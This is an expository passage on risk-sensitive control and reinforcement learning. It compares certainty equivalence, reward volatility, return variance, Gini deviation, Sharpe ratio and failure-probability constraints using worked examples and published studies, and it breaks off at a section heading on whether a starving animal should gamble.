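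Lopsided noise also changes where the controller aims. Tsiamis and colleagues give the example of a flying robot that drifts along a line and meets rare gusts, all in the same direction. Suppose a gust pushes it 10 units with probability 0.1, and control effort carries no penalty. The ordinary regulator aims 1 unit upwind to cancel the average push, so it ends up 1 unit upwind on most steps and 9 units downwind after a gust. The most cautious controller aims 5 units upwind, so it always ends up 5 units away on one side or the other. This makes its penalty a predictable 25 per step, but the ordinary regulator's penalty averages only 9. The cautious controller accepts the higher penalty because it counts a penalty below the forecast as just as bad as one above it, the same flaw that made the mean-variance agent refuse a free lottery ticket.

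Tsiamis and colleagues show that their controller, when it can fully observe the state, is also the best one for an ordinary per-step penalty with a heavier weight and a shifted set point. A designer could therefore build this caution into a drive function, but would first need to know the noise statistics.

### Drives that are not squared

Certainty equivalence depends on the penalty being exactly quadratic. If an agent aims for a deviation y, what it gains by aiming slightly closer to the set point depends on the average slope of its drive around y, which for small noise is

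$$E[D'(y+w)] \approx D'(y) + \frac{s}{2}D'''(y)$$

Noise has no effect on the slope of a squared drive, because the drive's third derivative is zero. It has a large effect when the drive is the fourth power of the distance. With this fourth-power drive, a one-step agent 1 unit from its set point corrects 41% of the deviation without noise and 86% with a noise variance of 1.

With the power of 4/3 from Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, by contrast, the drive's third derivative is negative on the side of larger distances, so an agent far from its set point corrects slightly less when noise increases. Yet the drive is convex, so the same agent would give something up to avoid the noise if it could. The second derivative determines how much an agent would give up to avoid a gamble, and the third determines how hard it works when it can't avoid one, so evidence about either behavior is weak evidence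 about the other.

Even symmetric noise can shift the agent's target if the drive is steeper on one side than the other. *Why "Suboptimal" Is Optimal* (Martin and Huey, 2008) covers ectotherms, animals such as lizards and insects whose body temperature depends on their surroundings. Their performance drops much faster above its peak temperature than below it, and they can't hold their body temperature steady. For a simulated animal whose fitness peaks at 40°C, the best average body temperature was 1.7°C lower, and aiming for that instead of 40°C raised fitness by more than 9%. The shift grows with the variance of body temperature and the asymmetry of the performance curve.

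Real animals fit this to some extent. The desert iguana sprints fastest at 41.1°C but prefers 38.5°C, though sprint speed is only a stand-in for fitness. Reversing the asymmetry should shift the preference upward instead, and *Energy conservation in hibernating endotherms* calculates that hibernating mammals save energy by choosing shelters warmer than the temperature at which they burn least. The pattern is less consistent in fish. According to *Aerobic scope and temperature preference in yellow tang (Zebrasoma flavescens)*, some species prefer the temperature at which they perform best, and others prefer a lower one.

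### People steering a noisy ball

Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010) tested certainty equivalence on people in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*. Six participants used a robotic handle to steer a virtual ball towards the centre of a line while random forces pushed it sideways at one of two noise levels. They lost points for the squared final error and the squared control they applied, and were told to keep their average loss low. An ordinary regulator would respond the same way to a given ball position at both noise levels.

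When the penalty on control was low, five of the six participants corrected a given position error significantly harder under higher noise, and four did when the penalty was high. Human movement noise probably grows with the strength of the motor command, which alone could have changed the best correction. The researchers limited this effect by rescaling the handle so that the hand moved over a similar range at both noise levels. They also simulated an ordinary regulator with delayed and noisy vision, and its corrections barely changed.

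The experiment had only six participants, although each completed 1,400 trials. A larger problem is that the conclusion depends on participants caring about points exactly as the experimenters scored them. Nagengast and colleagues considered a private penalty that levels off for large errors and rejected it because it would encourage risk-seeking. But a private penalty that grows faster than the square of the error would, like the fourth-power drive, produce the observed pattern without any aversion to an uncertain total. The experiment is good evidence against the ordinary regulator as a model of these movements, but it doesn't establish which kind of caution explains them.

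### Hard limits

Real controllers also have limits, such as a heater's maximum output. Chuang and colleagues prove that with one step left, limits don't disturb certainty equivalence, since the penalty ahead is still quadratic. With more steps left, limits can break it. Suppose an agent with two steps left is 1 unit from its set point and can move at most 1 unit per step. Without noise, it corrects 60% of the deviation at the first step. If it expects a push of 3 units in a random direction before the second step, it corrects 67%. After a push that size, the limit will keep it from correcting as much as it would like, so any deviation it leaves now adds more to later penalties than it would without noise.

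Chuang and colleagues therefore divide the possible states into regions and identify those where they can show that the noise-free solution is still best. They also require the state to stay within its limits under every possible disturbance, so a wider range of disturbances leaves even the noise-free controller with fewer permitted actions. In their model of a building heated and cooled through its concrete slabs, the noise-free controller was optimal over the entire operating range.

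## Can the variance of single rewards stand in for the variance of the return?

A penalty on single payments can't distinguish the offsetting plan from the all-or-nothing one, because it ignores how the payments vary together. But it is easier to work with than the variance of a total, since it splits into one term per step. So it would be useful to know whether an agent that keeps its single rewards steady also keeps its total predictable.

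Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, studied this with a quantity they call reward volatility. Let J be the average reward under the occupancy, which equals (1 − γ)E[G]. Reward volatility is the average squared distance of single rewards from J:

$$\nu^2 = (1-\gamma)\,E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (r_t - J)^2\Big]$$

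Their agent maximises J − λν², where λ is now a weight and not the occupancy. They show that volatility limits the variance of the return:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) \le \frac{\nu^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

### Where the bound comes from

The weights (1 − γ)γ^t add to 1, so (1 − γ)G is a weighted average of the rewards in a run, and (1 − γ)G − J is the same weighted average of their deviations from J. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Applying this to each run and averaging over runs gives (1 − γ)²Var(G) ≤ ν².

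We can also write down exactly what the inequality leaves out:

$$\nu^2 = (1-\gamma)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G) + E[\text{spread within a run}]$$

The spread within a run is the weighted average squared distance of its rewards from that run's own average. Volatility is therefore the sum of uncertainty about the total and fluctuation within runs. The bound is exact only if rewards are constant within each run.

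Under the can robot's best policy, about 98% of the volatility is fluctuation, which comes from the robot's regular stops to recharge. The policy earns 2 for each search and nothing for each recharge, so its volatility is about 0.86 and the bound on its return variance is 86. The actual variance is 1.44.

### How loose it is

If the rewards are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of the return is σ²/(1 − γ²), because discounting multiplies the variance of the reward at time t by γ^(2t). The bound is σ²/(1 − γ)², which is too high by a factor of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). If a single coin flip sets the same reward for every step, the variance of the return equals the bound.

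For cases in between, suppose the correlation between two rewards is κ when they are one step apart, κ² when they are two steps apart, and so on. The bound then exceeds the true variance by the factor

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma\kappa}{1+\gamma\kappa}$$

| Correlation κ between neighbouring rewards | Factor at γ = 0.9 | Factor at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 50 | 589 |
| 0 (independent) | 19 | 199 |
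| 0.5 | 7.2 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 11.5 |
| 1 (one flip fixes everything) | 1 | 1 |

An agent that minimises volatility can rank policies wrongly, because the bound is looser for some policies than for others, depending on how their rewards are correlated across steps. Suppose one policy earns 0 or 10 at each step by a fresh coin flip, and another flips once at the start and then earns either 3 at every step or 7 at every step. Both average 5 per step. The volatilities are 25 and 4, so the mean-volatility agent chooses the second policy, even though its return is less predictable. At γ = 0.9 the return variances are 132 and 400. Bisi and colleagues say that minimising volatility yields a low return variance, but the bound only guarantees an upper limit on that variance.

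### The algorithms

For a fixed policy, J is just a number, and an algorithm can treat (r − J)² as an ordinary cost. The expected discounted sum of these costs, X, satisfies a Bellman equation of the usual kind:

$$X(s,a) = \big(r(s,a) - J\big)^2 + \gamma\, E\big[X(s',a')\big]$$

The equation is linear, so standard methods for estimating values also estimate volatility. Improving the policy is harder, because a new policy has a new J, and this changes the cost of every reward. What helps is the earlier split of a squared penalty into variance and foreseeable deviation, which holds for any target y:

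$$E\big[(r-y)^2\big] = \nu^2 + (J-y)^2$$

where the average is again under the occupancy. Measuring deviations from the wrong centre can only overstate the volatility. So if a new policy looks better while the algorithm still measures deviations from the old policy's average, it really is better, by at least as much.

Bisi and colleagues use this in trust region volatility optimisation (TRVO), which adapts trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how much the action probabilities can change in one update. When updates are small, experience gathered under the old policy can still be used to estimate reasonably well how the new one will perform. TRVO makes these updates with r − λ(r − J)² in place of the reward, taking J from the old policy. In theory no update lowers the agent's score, but practical versions of TRPO use approximations that break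 this guarantee.

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, found a simpler route. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Run the current policy and set y to its average reward per step.
2. Find the policy with the highest expected return when r − λr² + 2λry replaces each reward r.

With y held fixed, the second step is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so a programmer can use any existing algorithm for it, including those that learn from data gathered under other policies. Zhang and colleagues prove that the true objective never falls from one round to the next.

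Completing the square shows what the agent is doing in the second step:

$$r - \lambda r^2 + 2\lambda r y = \lambda c^2 - \lambda (r-c)^2, \qquad c = y + \frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

In each round, the agent therefore has a squared drive whose set point for reward, c, is 1/(2λ) above its recent average reward. A reward above c is an overshoot, like a meal that is too large. Mean-variance had the same kind of limit, at 1/(2w) above the mean, beyond which a larger payoff lowered the score.

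The set point can keep the agent on a worse option. Suppose the agent can earn either 0 at every step or 10 at every step, and λ is 1. Neither option has any volatility, so their objective values are 0 and 10. But if the agent starts with the first option, y is 0 and the replacement turns each reward of 10 into 10 − 100 = −90. The agent therefore keeps the first option, and y stays at 0 in every later round. It would switch only if the difference between the two rewards were less than 1/λ. A method that makes small updates to the policy also gets stuck on the first option, because taking the better option occasionally raises volatility more than it raises average reward.

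### Early tests

Bisi and colleagues tested their methods on two financial tasks. In one, a simulated investor divides money between a liquid asset with fixed interest and an illiquid one that has changing interest and may default. A basic version of their algorithm achieved almost the same trade-offs between average return and return variance as an earlier method designed for return variance, with lower volatility. Using the proxy therefore sacrificed little in this task, which is some evidence that the ceiling matters less than the single-flip example suggests.

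The other task was trading the S&P 500 index, using daily prices from the 1980s to 2019 in episodes of 50 days. TRVO gave better combinations of average return and volatility than ordinary TRPO with an exponential utility applied to each reward. This comparison measured risk only by volatility. Bisi and colleagues did not test live trading, where the new data would differ from the training data, but left it to future work.

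Zhang and colleagues used eight robot tasks from the Mujoco physics simulator, and added random noise to every action because the robots' movements are normally deterministic. They combined their method with TD3, a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, and trained it for a million steps with λ = 1. They compared it with plain TD3, TRVO and three methods that penalise the variance of the return directly.

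They scored TD3 and the two volatility methods on the mean minus the variance of the total reward in 100 test episodes, so this was a test of volatility as a proxy. Their method beat plain TD3 on six tasks and TRVO on seven. On the six where it beat TD3, the changes relative to TD3 were:

| Task | Average return | Variance of return | Average divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −44% | −98% | +285% |
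| Ant | −53% | −96% | +130% |
| Walker2d | −55% | −88% | +30% |
| Hopper | −3% | −71% | +81% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% | +42% |
| Inverted double pendulum | +1% | −41% | +32% |

Some of the reduction in variance comes from the returns being smaller. If a robot's returns all shrink by 55%, their variance falls by 80% without the robot becoming any more consistent, and this accounts for most of the result on Walker2d. The result on Hopper is more convincing, because the variance fell by 71% with almost no loss of return.

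The three methods that penalise return variance learned almost nothing, except for one that did reasonably well on a single task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that volatility is more efficient and scalable to optimise, and their tests support this for the algorithms they compared. They suspect the problem in two of these algorithms is that the update rule squares the total, which makes the updates erratic, but an objective can use the total without squaring it.

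### Uneven rewards without any risk

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, object to any use of volatility as a stand-in for the variance of the return. Uneven rewards give positive volatility even when the total is certain, as with the late payment plan, so an agent may give up income to avoid something that isn't a risk.

The can robot does this. Replacing the return variance with its bound turns a mean-variance weight of w into λ = w/(1 − γ), so the earlier examples' w of 0.05 becomes a λ of 0.5. With that weight, the robot searches until its charge is low and then waits there forever, collecting 1 can per step. It never recharges, because recharging brings a reward of 0, well below its average. Its expected return falls from 13.8 to 11.8, while the return variance falls only from 1.44 to 1.13. A robot that penalised the actual return variance would make this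 change only if w were above 6.2.

Luo and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a maze. The agent loses 1 point per move and earns a fixed reward for reaching the goal. The shorter route crosses a square where the reward is randomly −15, −1 or 13 points, with an average of −1. The longer route has no randomness, so a risk-averse agent should take it.

Raising the goal reward makes success more valuable and leaves the variance of the safe route's return at zero. But the variance of the single rewards along that route rises from 10 with a goal reward of 10 to about 36 with a goal reward of 20, and it would be 139 with a goal reward of 40. When Luo and colleagues ran Zhang's method with λ = 0.2, the agent found the safe route with a goal reward of 20 but not with a goal reward of 40.

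In their calculation, an untrained agent wanders until the episode ends after 100 moves, which makes y about −0.1. The replacement then turns a goal reward of 20 into −60.7, a goal reward of 40 into −281.5, and the reward for an ordinary move into −1.16. With these replaced rewards, wandering for the whole episode gives a return of about −111. Walking to the goal gives about −72 when the goal reward is 20 but about −290 when it is 40, so with the larger reward the agent learns to stay away from the goal.

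This failure comes from the objective itself. With the maze's discount factor of 0.999 and no reward after the episode ends, J − λν² is −0.29 for the safe route to a goal worth 40 and −0.11 for wandering, so even a perfect optimiser would not finish the maze by the safe route. In the trap with constant rewards of 0 and 10, the objective was higher for the better option, but the algorithm couldn't reach it.

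Dividing all the rewards by ten and keeping λ the same doesn't fix this. Like w, λ has units, so the agent would become less risk-averse.

### Gini deviation

Luo and colleagues propose replacing the variance with the Gini deviation of the return, which is half the average absolute difference between the totals of two independent runs. For a coin flip between 0 and 25, two runs differ by 25 half of the time, so the Gini deviation is 6.25. Doubling the stakes doubles the Gini deviation but quadruples the variance. The Gini deviation applies to whole returns, so uneven rewards incur no penalty if their total is always the same.

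In the maze, the Gini agent learned the safe route whether the goal reward was 20 or 40. The methods based on return variance did worse at 40, although one of them had done well at 20. In a lunar landing game with a noisy bonus for landing on the right, the Gini agent earned about as much as a risk-neutral one and landed on the left more often. Zhang's method never learned to land, because the replacement made the large reward for a successful landing negative.

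Their robot tests were more favourable to volatility. When they added noise to the reward in one region of the track, Zhang's method learned to avoid that region in all three tasks. Noise that depends on location adds to both the volatility and the variance of the return, so avoiding it to reduce one also reduces the other. They then made the noise shrink as the robot moved forward, and only the Gini agent clearly tended to advance.

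The Gini deviation also has drawbacks. The agent has to complete a batch of runs before each update, 50 in the maze. And with a weight above 1, the agent can turn down free gains, as it can under mean-variance. The free ticket with a 10% chance of 100 has a mean of 10 and a Gini deviation of 9, so it scores −0.8 at a weight of 1.2, which Luo and colleagues used in the maze.

Luo and colleagues later compared nine measures of how much the return varies. Variance, and a version of it that counts only low totals, again gave unstable updates. The Gini deviation and the distance from the mean down to the CVaR were the most reliable across maze, landing and simulated robot tasks. These results weaken the practical case for volatility, since they show that neural networks can learn from a penalty on the total if the penalty doesn't square it. The comparison didn't include volatility, so it doesn't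 show which approach learns faster.

### When single rewards matter in themselves

Bisi and colleagues proposed volatility both as a proxy for return variance and as a useful measure in its own right. They argue that some losses matter when they happen, even if later gains make up for them. A bank, for example, monitors the risk of its trading positions every day, and may stop a trader after one very bad day rather than wait for the end of the week. They accept that return variance may be appropriate for an investment that nobody evaluates until the end of the year.

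Their example is a choice between two deterministic loops. In one, the rewards alternate between a gain and a loss of about 1, and in the other between a gain and a loss of about 10. A mean-variance agent chooses the second loop if its return is even slightly higher, because neither return is uncertain. Bisi and colleagues consider this a failure to account for short-term risk. Luo and colleagues would instead object to choosing the first loop, because that gives up income when nothing is at risk.

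Which side is right depends on what a reward stands for. A trader's daily profit is a real result on a particular day, but the goal reward in a maze is a training signal whose timing the programmer chooses. The programmer can even use reward shaping to move rewards between steps so that the discounted total of every run changes by the same constant. This leaves the variance of the return unchanged but can raise or lower the volatility considerably. Volatility is therefore meaningful only if the timing of rewards means something outside the program.

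The argument about interim losses also holds only for large losses on single days, not for smaller losses that build up over many days. Suppose one account alternates between gaining 1 and losing 1 for 100 days, and another loses 1 on each of the first 50 days and gains 1 on each of the last 50. Without discounting, both have an average daily reward of 0 and a volatility of 1. But halfway through, the second account is down by 50, while the first is never down by more than 1. To limit losses that build up, the designer would have to penalise the account balance, which is a stock rather than a flow.

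### A moving target and a fixed one

Volatility resembles the battery agent's penalty, but it measures deviation from the agent's own average instead of from a set point. For a fixed set point y, the identity from the algorithms adds a term, (J − y)², for being at the wrong level on average. Volatility lacks this term, so a battery that always stays at 5% has zero volatility even if the set point is 50%. Measuring deviation from the agent's own average therefore suits variables that have no correct level, such as income, but would be dangerous for body temperature.

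A fixed target has the opposite weakness. If a designer sets the target for daily income at 5 and the agent finds a way to earn 10 every day, a squared penalty subtracts 25 a day because the agent earns more than the target. The moving target would rise to 10 if the learning algorithm could reach that level.

The difference also affects how hard it is to find the best policy. With a fixed target, the objective is linear in occupancy. Variance around an average that changes with the policy is concave in occupancy, so subtracting it makes the objective convex. A convex objective reaches its maximum at an extreme point, so at least one of the best policies makes no random choices. But the objective can have several peaks, and the agent that stayed at 0 when it could have earned 10 was at the lower of two.

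### Newer methods

*Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ma, Liu and Xia, 2025) avoids having to choose λ by maximizing the Sharpe ratio. This standard measure in finance is the average reward minus a risk-free reward, divided by the standard deviation. For agents that run indefinitely, the paper uses the steady-state variance, the long-run average squared distance of single rewards from their long-run average. It also treats the discounted version of this variance, which is reward volatility.

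Dynamic programming can't maximise a ratio directly, so Ma and colleagues' algorithm solves a series of problems that trade the squared mean against the variance. Each solution has a higher Sharpe ratio than the last, and the algorithm uses that ratio to set the weight for the next problem. They prove that the sequence reaches the best possible ratio under their assumptions, whereas earlier methods could stop at a local maximum.

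The Sharpe ratio has no units, so changing the rewards from dollars to cents does not change it, but it still penalises uneven rewards. The can robot can earn 1 per step without risk by always waiting at high charge. Measured against that risk-free reward, its recharging policy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.41, while searching until the charge is low and then waiting has a ratio of 0.47. An agent that maximised this ratio would also stop recharging.

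Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, deal with the total itself. For problems with a fixed number of steps, they alternate between a target and a policy much as Zhang and colleagues do, but the target y is now for the total. With y fixed, the agent maximises

$$E[G] - w\,E\big[(G-y)^2\big]$$

The penalty depends on the whole run, but adding the reward collected so far to the state turns the problem into an ordinary one that dynamic programming can solve. The larger state requires more computation, but deterministic rewards no longer count as risky, however uneven they are.

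Their algorithm reaches a local optimum after finitely many rounds, and they give a condition under which that optimum is the best overall. The standard multi-period investment problem meets this condition, and there the algorithm reproduces a well-known solution from 2000. In numerical examples, it found the best policy for investing and for managing a queue, but only local optima for managing an inventory.

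In a maze like the one above, the starting target could decide whether the agent keeps wandering or takes the safe route. Without discounting, an agent that wanders for 100 moves has a total of −100, and one that takes the safe route to a goal worth 40 has a total of 30. With w = 0.2 and a starting target of −100, the safe route scores −3,350 and wandering scores −100, so the agent keeps wandering. With a starting target of 30, it takes the safe route at once. Because the target is a single number, a designer can try several starting values and keep the policy with the best mean-variance score.

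## Is avoiding death the same as avoiding a bad total?

In most of the examples so far, an agent could make up for a bad step with a good one later. An explosion at a chemical plant, however, puts the plant in an absorbing failure state, which is a state, such as death or breakdown, that the agent can never leave. A designer can limit the chance that a run ever reaches such a state, or limit the chance that its total return falls below some threshold, and these two limits can lead to opposite policies.

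Suppose a plant runs for ten days. At high pressure it earns 20 a day, with a 2% chance of exploding at the end of each day. At low pressure it never explodes and usually earns 10 a day, but in 10% of runs a customer withdraws and it earns only 4 a day.

| | High pressure | Low pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 183 | 94 |
| Chance of an explosion | 18% | 0 |
| Chance of a total below 50 | 4% | 10% |
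| CVaR at 10% | 61.6 | 40 |

If at most 5% of runs may explode, high pressure is ruled out. Requiring instead that at most 5% of runs end with a total below 50 rules out low pressure. More than three quarters of the runs that explode have already earned at least 60, so their totals are still above 50. CVaR at 10% also favours high pressure.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, treat avoiding death and avoiding a bad total as separate concerns. In their plant example, the return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate for the same number to account for an explosion that may kill people.

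Geibel and Wysotzki also simulated a tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller sets the outflow at each of 16 steps and is penalized by the squared difference between the outflow and an ideal rate of 0.8. The inflow is random, and the tank level has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. A controller that always chooses 0.8 gets the best possible return, 0, in every run, so its return has no variance. But with the inflows they describe, the tank level would leave the permitted range in more than 40% of runs. They also tried an earlier learning algorithm with a setting for how cautious it is about the spread of the return, and changing that setting made no real difference to the result.

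### Death as an expected sum

Geibel and Wysotzki show that the probability of ever failing is an ordinary expected sum, although it seems to concern whole runs, as the return criteria do. The agent receives a penalty of 1 when a run reaches a failure state and 0 at all other times. A run can fail only once, so its penalties add up to 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, and their average over runs is the probability of failure. For the plant at high pressure, the expected penalty is 0.02 on the first day, 0.0196 on the second and so on, which adds up to 0.18 over ten days.

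The lowest achievable failure probability f therefore satisfies a Bellman equation. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 in a safe final state, such as a goal. Everywhere else,

$$f(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, f(s')$$

An agent that minimises its chance of dying is risk-neutral about a penalty of 1 for dying, and needs no record of its past.

This works only if the charge is not discounted. At γ = 0.9, a death at step 22 would count as slightly less than 0.1, so an agent with a 10% limit on the discounted charge could plan to die at that step with certainty. Geibel and Wysotzki tried learning with a discounted charge, which prevents their algorithm from oscillating, but still checked the limit against the true probability of death.

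We can also write the chance of a low total as an expected sum, by giving a penalty of 1 at the end of any run whose total is below the threshold. But the agent then has to know its total so far, which the designer must add to the state. Suppose two robots are in the same place with the same battery charge and one step left, and the threshold is 50. Each can take a sure 5 or a 20% chance of 50. The robot that has already collected 45 should take the sure 5, while the one that has collected nothing should gamble.

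A large negative reward for dying is a simpler way to discourage failure, but a designer can't tell from its size how often the agent will die. Geibel and Wysotzki instead maximise ξE[G] − f, where f is now the failure probability of the agent's policy and ξ is the weight on the return. They start with ξ = 0, so that the agent only tries to avoid failure, and raise ξ until the failure probability reaches the limit. If the return and the failure term are discounted equally, each value of ξ is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ for dying, so the algorithm is in effect searching for the right penalty.

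When Geibel and Wysotzki allowed the tank to leave its range in 10% of runs, their learned controller had a total squared deviation of 0.020, compared with 0.048 for an earlier method based on mathematical programming. Most of this advantage probably comes from feedback, because the learned controller observes the tank level while the earlier method fixes all 16 outflows in advance. When the learned controller also had to fix them in advance, its deviation rose to 0.062.

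### Carrying a risk allowance through a run

A limit on the whole run doesn't determine how much risk the agent should accept later in the run. Suppose a robot is allowed to collide in at most 10% of runs, and noise pushes it into a crowded area where even the safest route has a 30% chance of collision. It can't meet a 10% limit from there. To stay within 10% overall, the robot must keep its collision risk below 10% in the runs where this doesn't happen.

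*A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management* (Huynh, Kogan and Frazzoli, 2013) lets the allowance change during the run, as long as its average over everything that could happen next equals its present value. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. If the allowance is now 10% and the next step has a one-in-four chance of leading into the crowded area, the robot can plan on an allowance of 34% there and 2% elsewhere, because 0.25 × 34% + 0.75 × 2% = 10%.

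At the end of the run, the allowance must be 1 if the robot has collided, and can be anything from 0 to 1 if it hasn't. Writing q₀ for the allowance at the start and q_T for the allowance at the end, we get

$$P(\text{collision}) \le E[q_T] = q_0$$

The inequality holds because q_T is 1 in every run with a collision and at least 0 in the others. The equality holds because the average allowance never changes.

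The controller treats the allowance as part of the state and chooses how it will respond to the noise. If the allowance is at least as high as the collision probability of the best policy without a limit, the robot can follow that policy. If the allowance is below the lowest achievable collision probability, no policy can meet it.

The allowance can also make the robot's behaviour random. Suppose a safe route earns 10, and a fast one earns 20 on average with a 20% chance of collision. With a limit of 10%, the robot can flip a coin to set its allowance to either 0 or 20%, then take the matching route. It earns 15 on average, whereas a robot that can't randomise must take the safe route every time.

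Huynh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing an area with obstacles while random noise pushed it off course. The shortest routes to the goal went through narrow corridors. The robot gained 1,000 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for a collision. It also lost points for the energy it used, and later gains and losses were discounted. The table gives the average score, which is minus the average cost.

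| Allowed chance of collision | Observed collisions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49.3% | 125.2 |
| 40% | 40.1% | 115.5 |
| 30% | 28.2% | 76.8 |
| 20% | 15.6% | 65.8 |
| 10% | 10.2% | 58.0 |
| 5% | 4.2% | 42.5 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 19.4 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 18.9 |

The robot's collision rates stayed close to their limits. Two were slightly above, but the differences are within sampling error for 5,000 runs per limit. Reducing the collision rate from 49% to 10% more than halved the score.

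Some of the computed policies were also not the best available. If the robot used the policy for the 40% limit in 60% of runs and the policy for the 10% limit in the rest, it would collide in about 28% of runs and score 92.5 on average. The policy computed for the 30% limit had the same collision rate but scored only 76.8.

### What a safety limit guarantees

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe the usual approach as maximising expected return subject to a safety constraint. They point out that researchers formulate this constraint in many ways but have seldom examined how the formulations are related, and they set out some of the mathematical relations.

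The choice of constraint greatly affects what a designer can promise. Suppose a run has 100 steps and an unsafe step isn't necessarily fatal.

| Limit | Share of runs that could include an unsafe step |
|---|---|
| A 1% chance of being unsafe at each step | Up to 100% (63% if the steps are independent) |
| An average of 0.1 unsafe steps per run | Up to 10% |
| A 10% chance of any unsafe step in the run | Up to 10% |
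| No unsafe steps, with certainty | 0 |

A limit on the average number of unsafe steps can be stricter than necessary for keeping the chance of any unsafe step low. If 2% of runs have ten unsafe steps each and the rest have none, the average is 0.2, which exceeds a limit of 0.1 even though only 2% of runs have any unsafe steps. When failure is absorbing and is counted once, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's method, the average number of failures equals the chance of any failure.

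The strength of the guarantee depends on the information available to the method. Huynh and colleagues assume a known model of how the robot moves and how strong the noise is. They prove that their algorithm's solution becomes increasingly certain to meet the limit as the algorithm takes more samples, but not that it will meet the limit after any particular amount of computing. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm can learn without a model, using neural networks for large problems. They accept that it gives no guarantee in advance and that they can only estimate the finished controller's failure rate.

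Such estimates are weak evidence about very rare failures. If 5,000 runs produce no collisions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.06% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. The limit also applies only to the finished controller. An agent that learns from experience which states are fatal has to reach some of them first, so it has to be trained in a simulator if real failures would kill people.

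### Survival and exponential utility

So far, we have treated an agent as either safe or dead, but in many bodies and machines a deviation from the set point only raises the chance of death. Let c(H) be the hazard of internal state H, defined so that the agent survives a step in that state with probability exp(−c(H)). When the hazard is small, it is roughly the chance of dying on that step.

To survive a whole run, the agent has to survive every step. For a given path of internal states, we multiply the chances, which adds up the hazards in the exponent. Averaging over paths gives

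$$P(\text{survival}) = E\Big[e^{-\sum_t c(H_t)}\Big]$$

This survival identity has the form of exponential utility, with the cumulative hazard as the total cost C. A risk-averse agent minimises (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)] with a positive θ. But maximising survival means minimising the same expression with θ = −1, which makes the agent risk-seeking about cumulative hazard.

For example, an agent with a guaranteed cumulative hazard of 1 survives with probability 0.37. If a coin flip decides whether the hazard is 0 or 2, the agent survives with probability 0.57, the average of the survival probabilities 1 and 0.14. An agent that minimises expected hazard is indifferent between the two options, since both have an expected hazard of 1. An entropic agent with θ = 1 would treat the coin flip as equivalent to a guaranteed hazard of 1.43, so it would choose the guaranteed hazard of 1 instead.

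The coin flip is better for survival because an agent can't die twice. Raising the hazard from 0 to 1 lowers the chance of survival by 63 percentage points, and raising it from 1 to 2 lowers it by only another 23. When all the hazards are small, the coin flip's advantage hardly matters. A certain hazard of 0.01 gives a survival probability of 99.005%, and a coin flip between 0 and 0.02 gives 99.010%. A designer whose agent rarely dies can therefore minimise expected hazard with little loss.

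This is consistent with the earlier result that an agent minimising its chance of death is risk-neutral. If the state includes whether the agent is alive, the chance of survival is an ordinary expected sum. If we leave death out of the state and keep only the hazards, the same objective becomes an exponential of their total.

Dynamic programming can handle this form too. In *Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas (2016) studies costs that multiply from step to step until the run ends. In the exponential case, the agent minimises the average of exp(C). For survival, the factors are exp(−c) and the agent maximises the average of their product.

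A squared drive can itself serve as a hazard, or rate of death. *Conditioning diffusion processes with killing rates* (Mazzolo and Monthus, 2022) studies randomly moving particles that die at a rate depending on their position. In one example, the rate grows with the squared distance from a central point. If a particle starts at the centre and moves at random until its expected cumulative hazard is 1, its chance of survival is about 52%. If the cumulative hazard were exactly 1 on every path, the chance would be only 37%.

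Ito and Kashima (2026), in *Control Realization of Schrödinger Bridges over Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, find that a survival probability appears in a control problem that doesn't involve death. Their controller minimises expected state costs plus a penalty for departing from a reference policy that chooses inputs at random. If the final state is unrestricted, the lowest total the controller can reach is minus the logarithm of the probability of surviving if the inputs followed the reference policy and the state costs were hazards.

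### Is a drive a survival probability?

Yoshida and colleagues mention an argument by Hulme and colleagues that the properties of the drive function are compatible with survival curves in nature. The simplest version sets the drive equal to the hazard, so D(H) is minus the logarithm of the chance of surviving a step. An agent that minimises its expected summed drive then maximises the average logarithm of its survival probability, which isn't the same as maximising survival.

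The hungry agent from the earlier coin toss shows the difference. It is at −4 and can take a guaranteed meal of 2 or toss a coin for a meal of 4 or nothing. Suppose it faces one step of hazard after eating, equal to *a* times the squared distance from its set point.

| a | Survival with the certain meal | Survival with the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 52% |

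With a per-step penalty, the agent takes the certain meal in all three cases, because multiplying a penalty by a constant doesn't change which option is better. An agent that maximises its chance of survival switches to the coin toss once a is above about 0.15. That chance is a bell-shaped function of distance from the set point, concave near it and convex further out, so the agent avoids small gambles when it is close and seeks them when it is far away.

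### Should a starving animal gamble?

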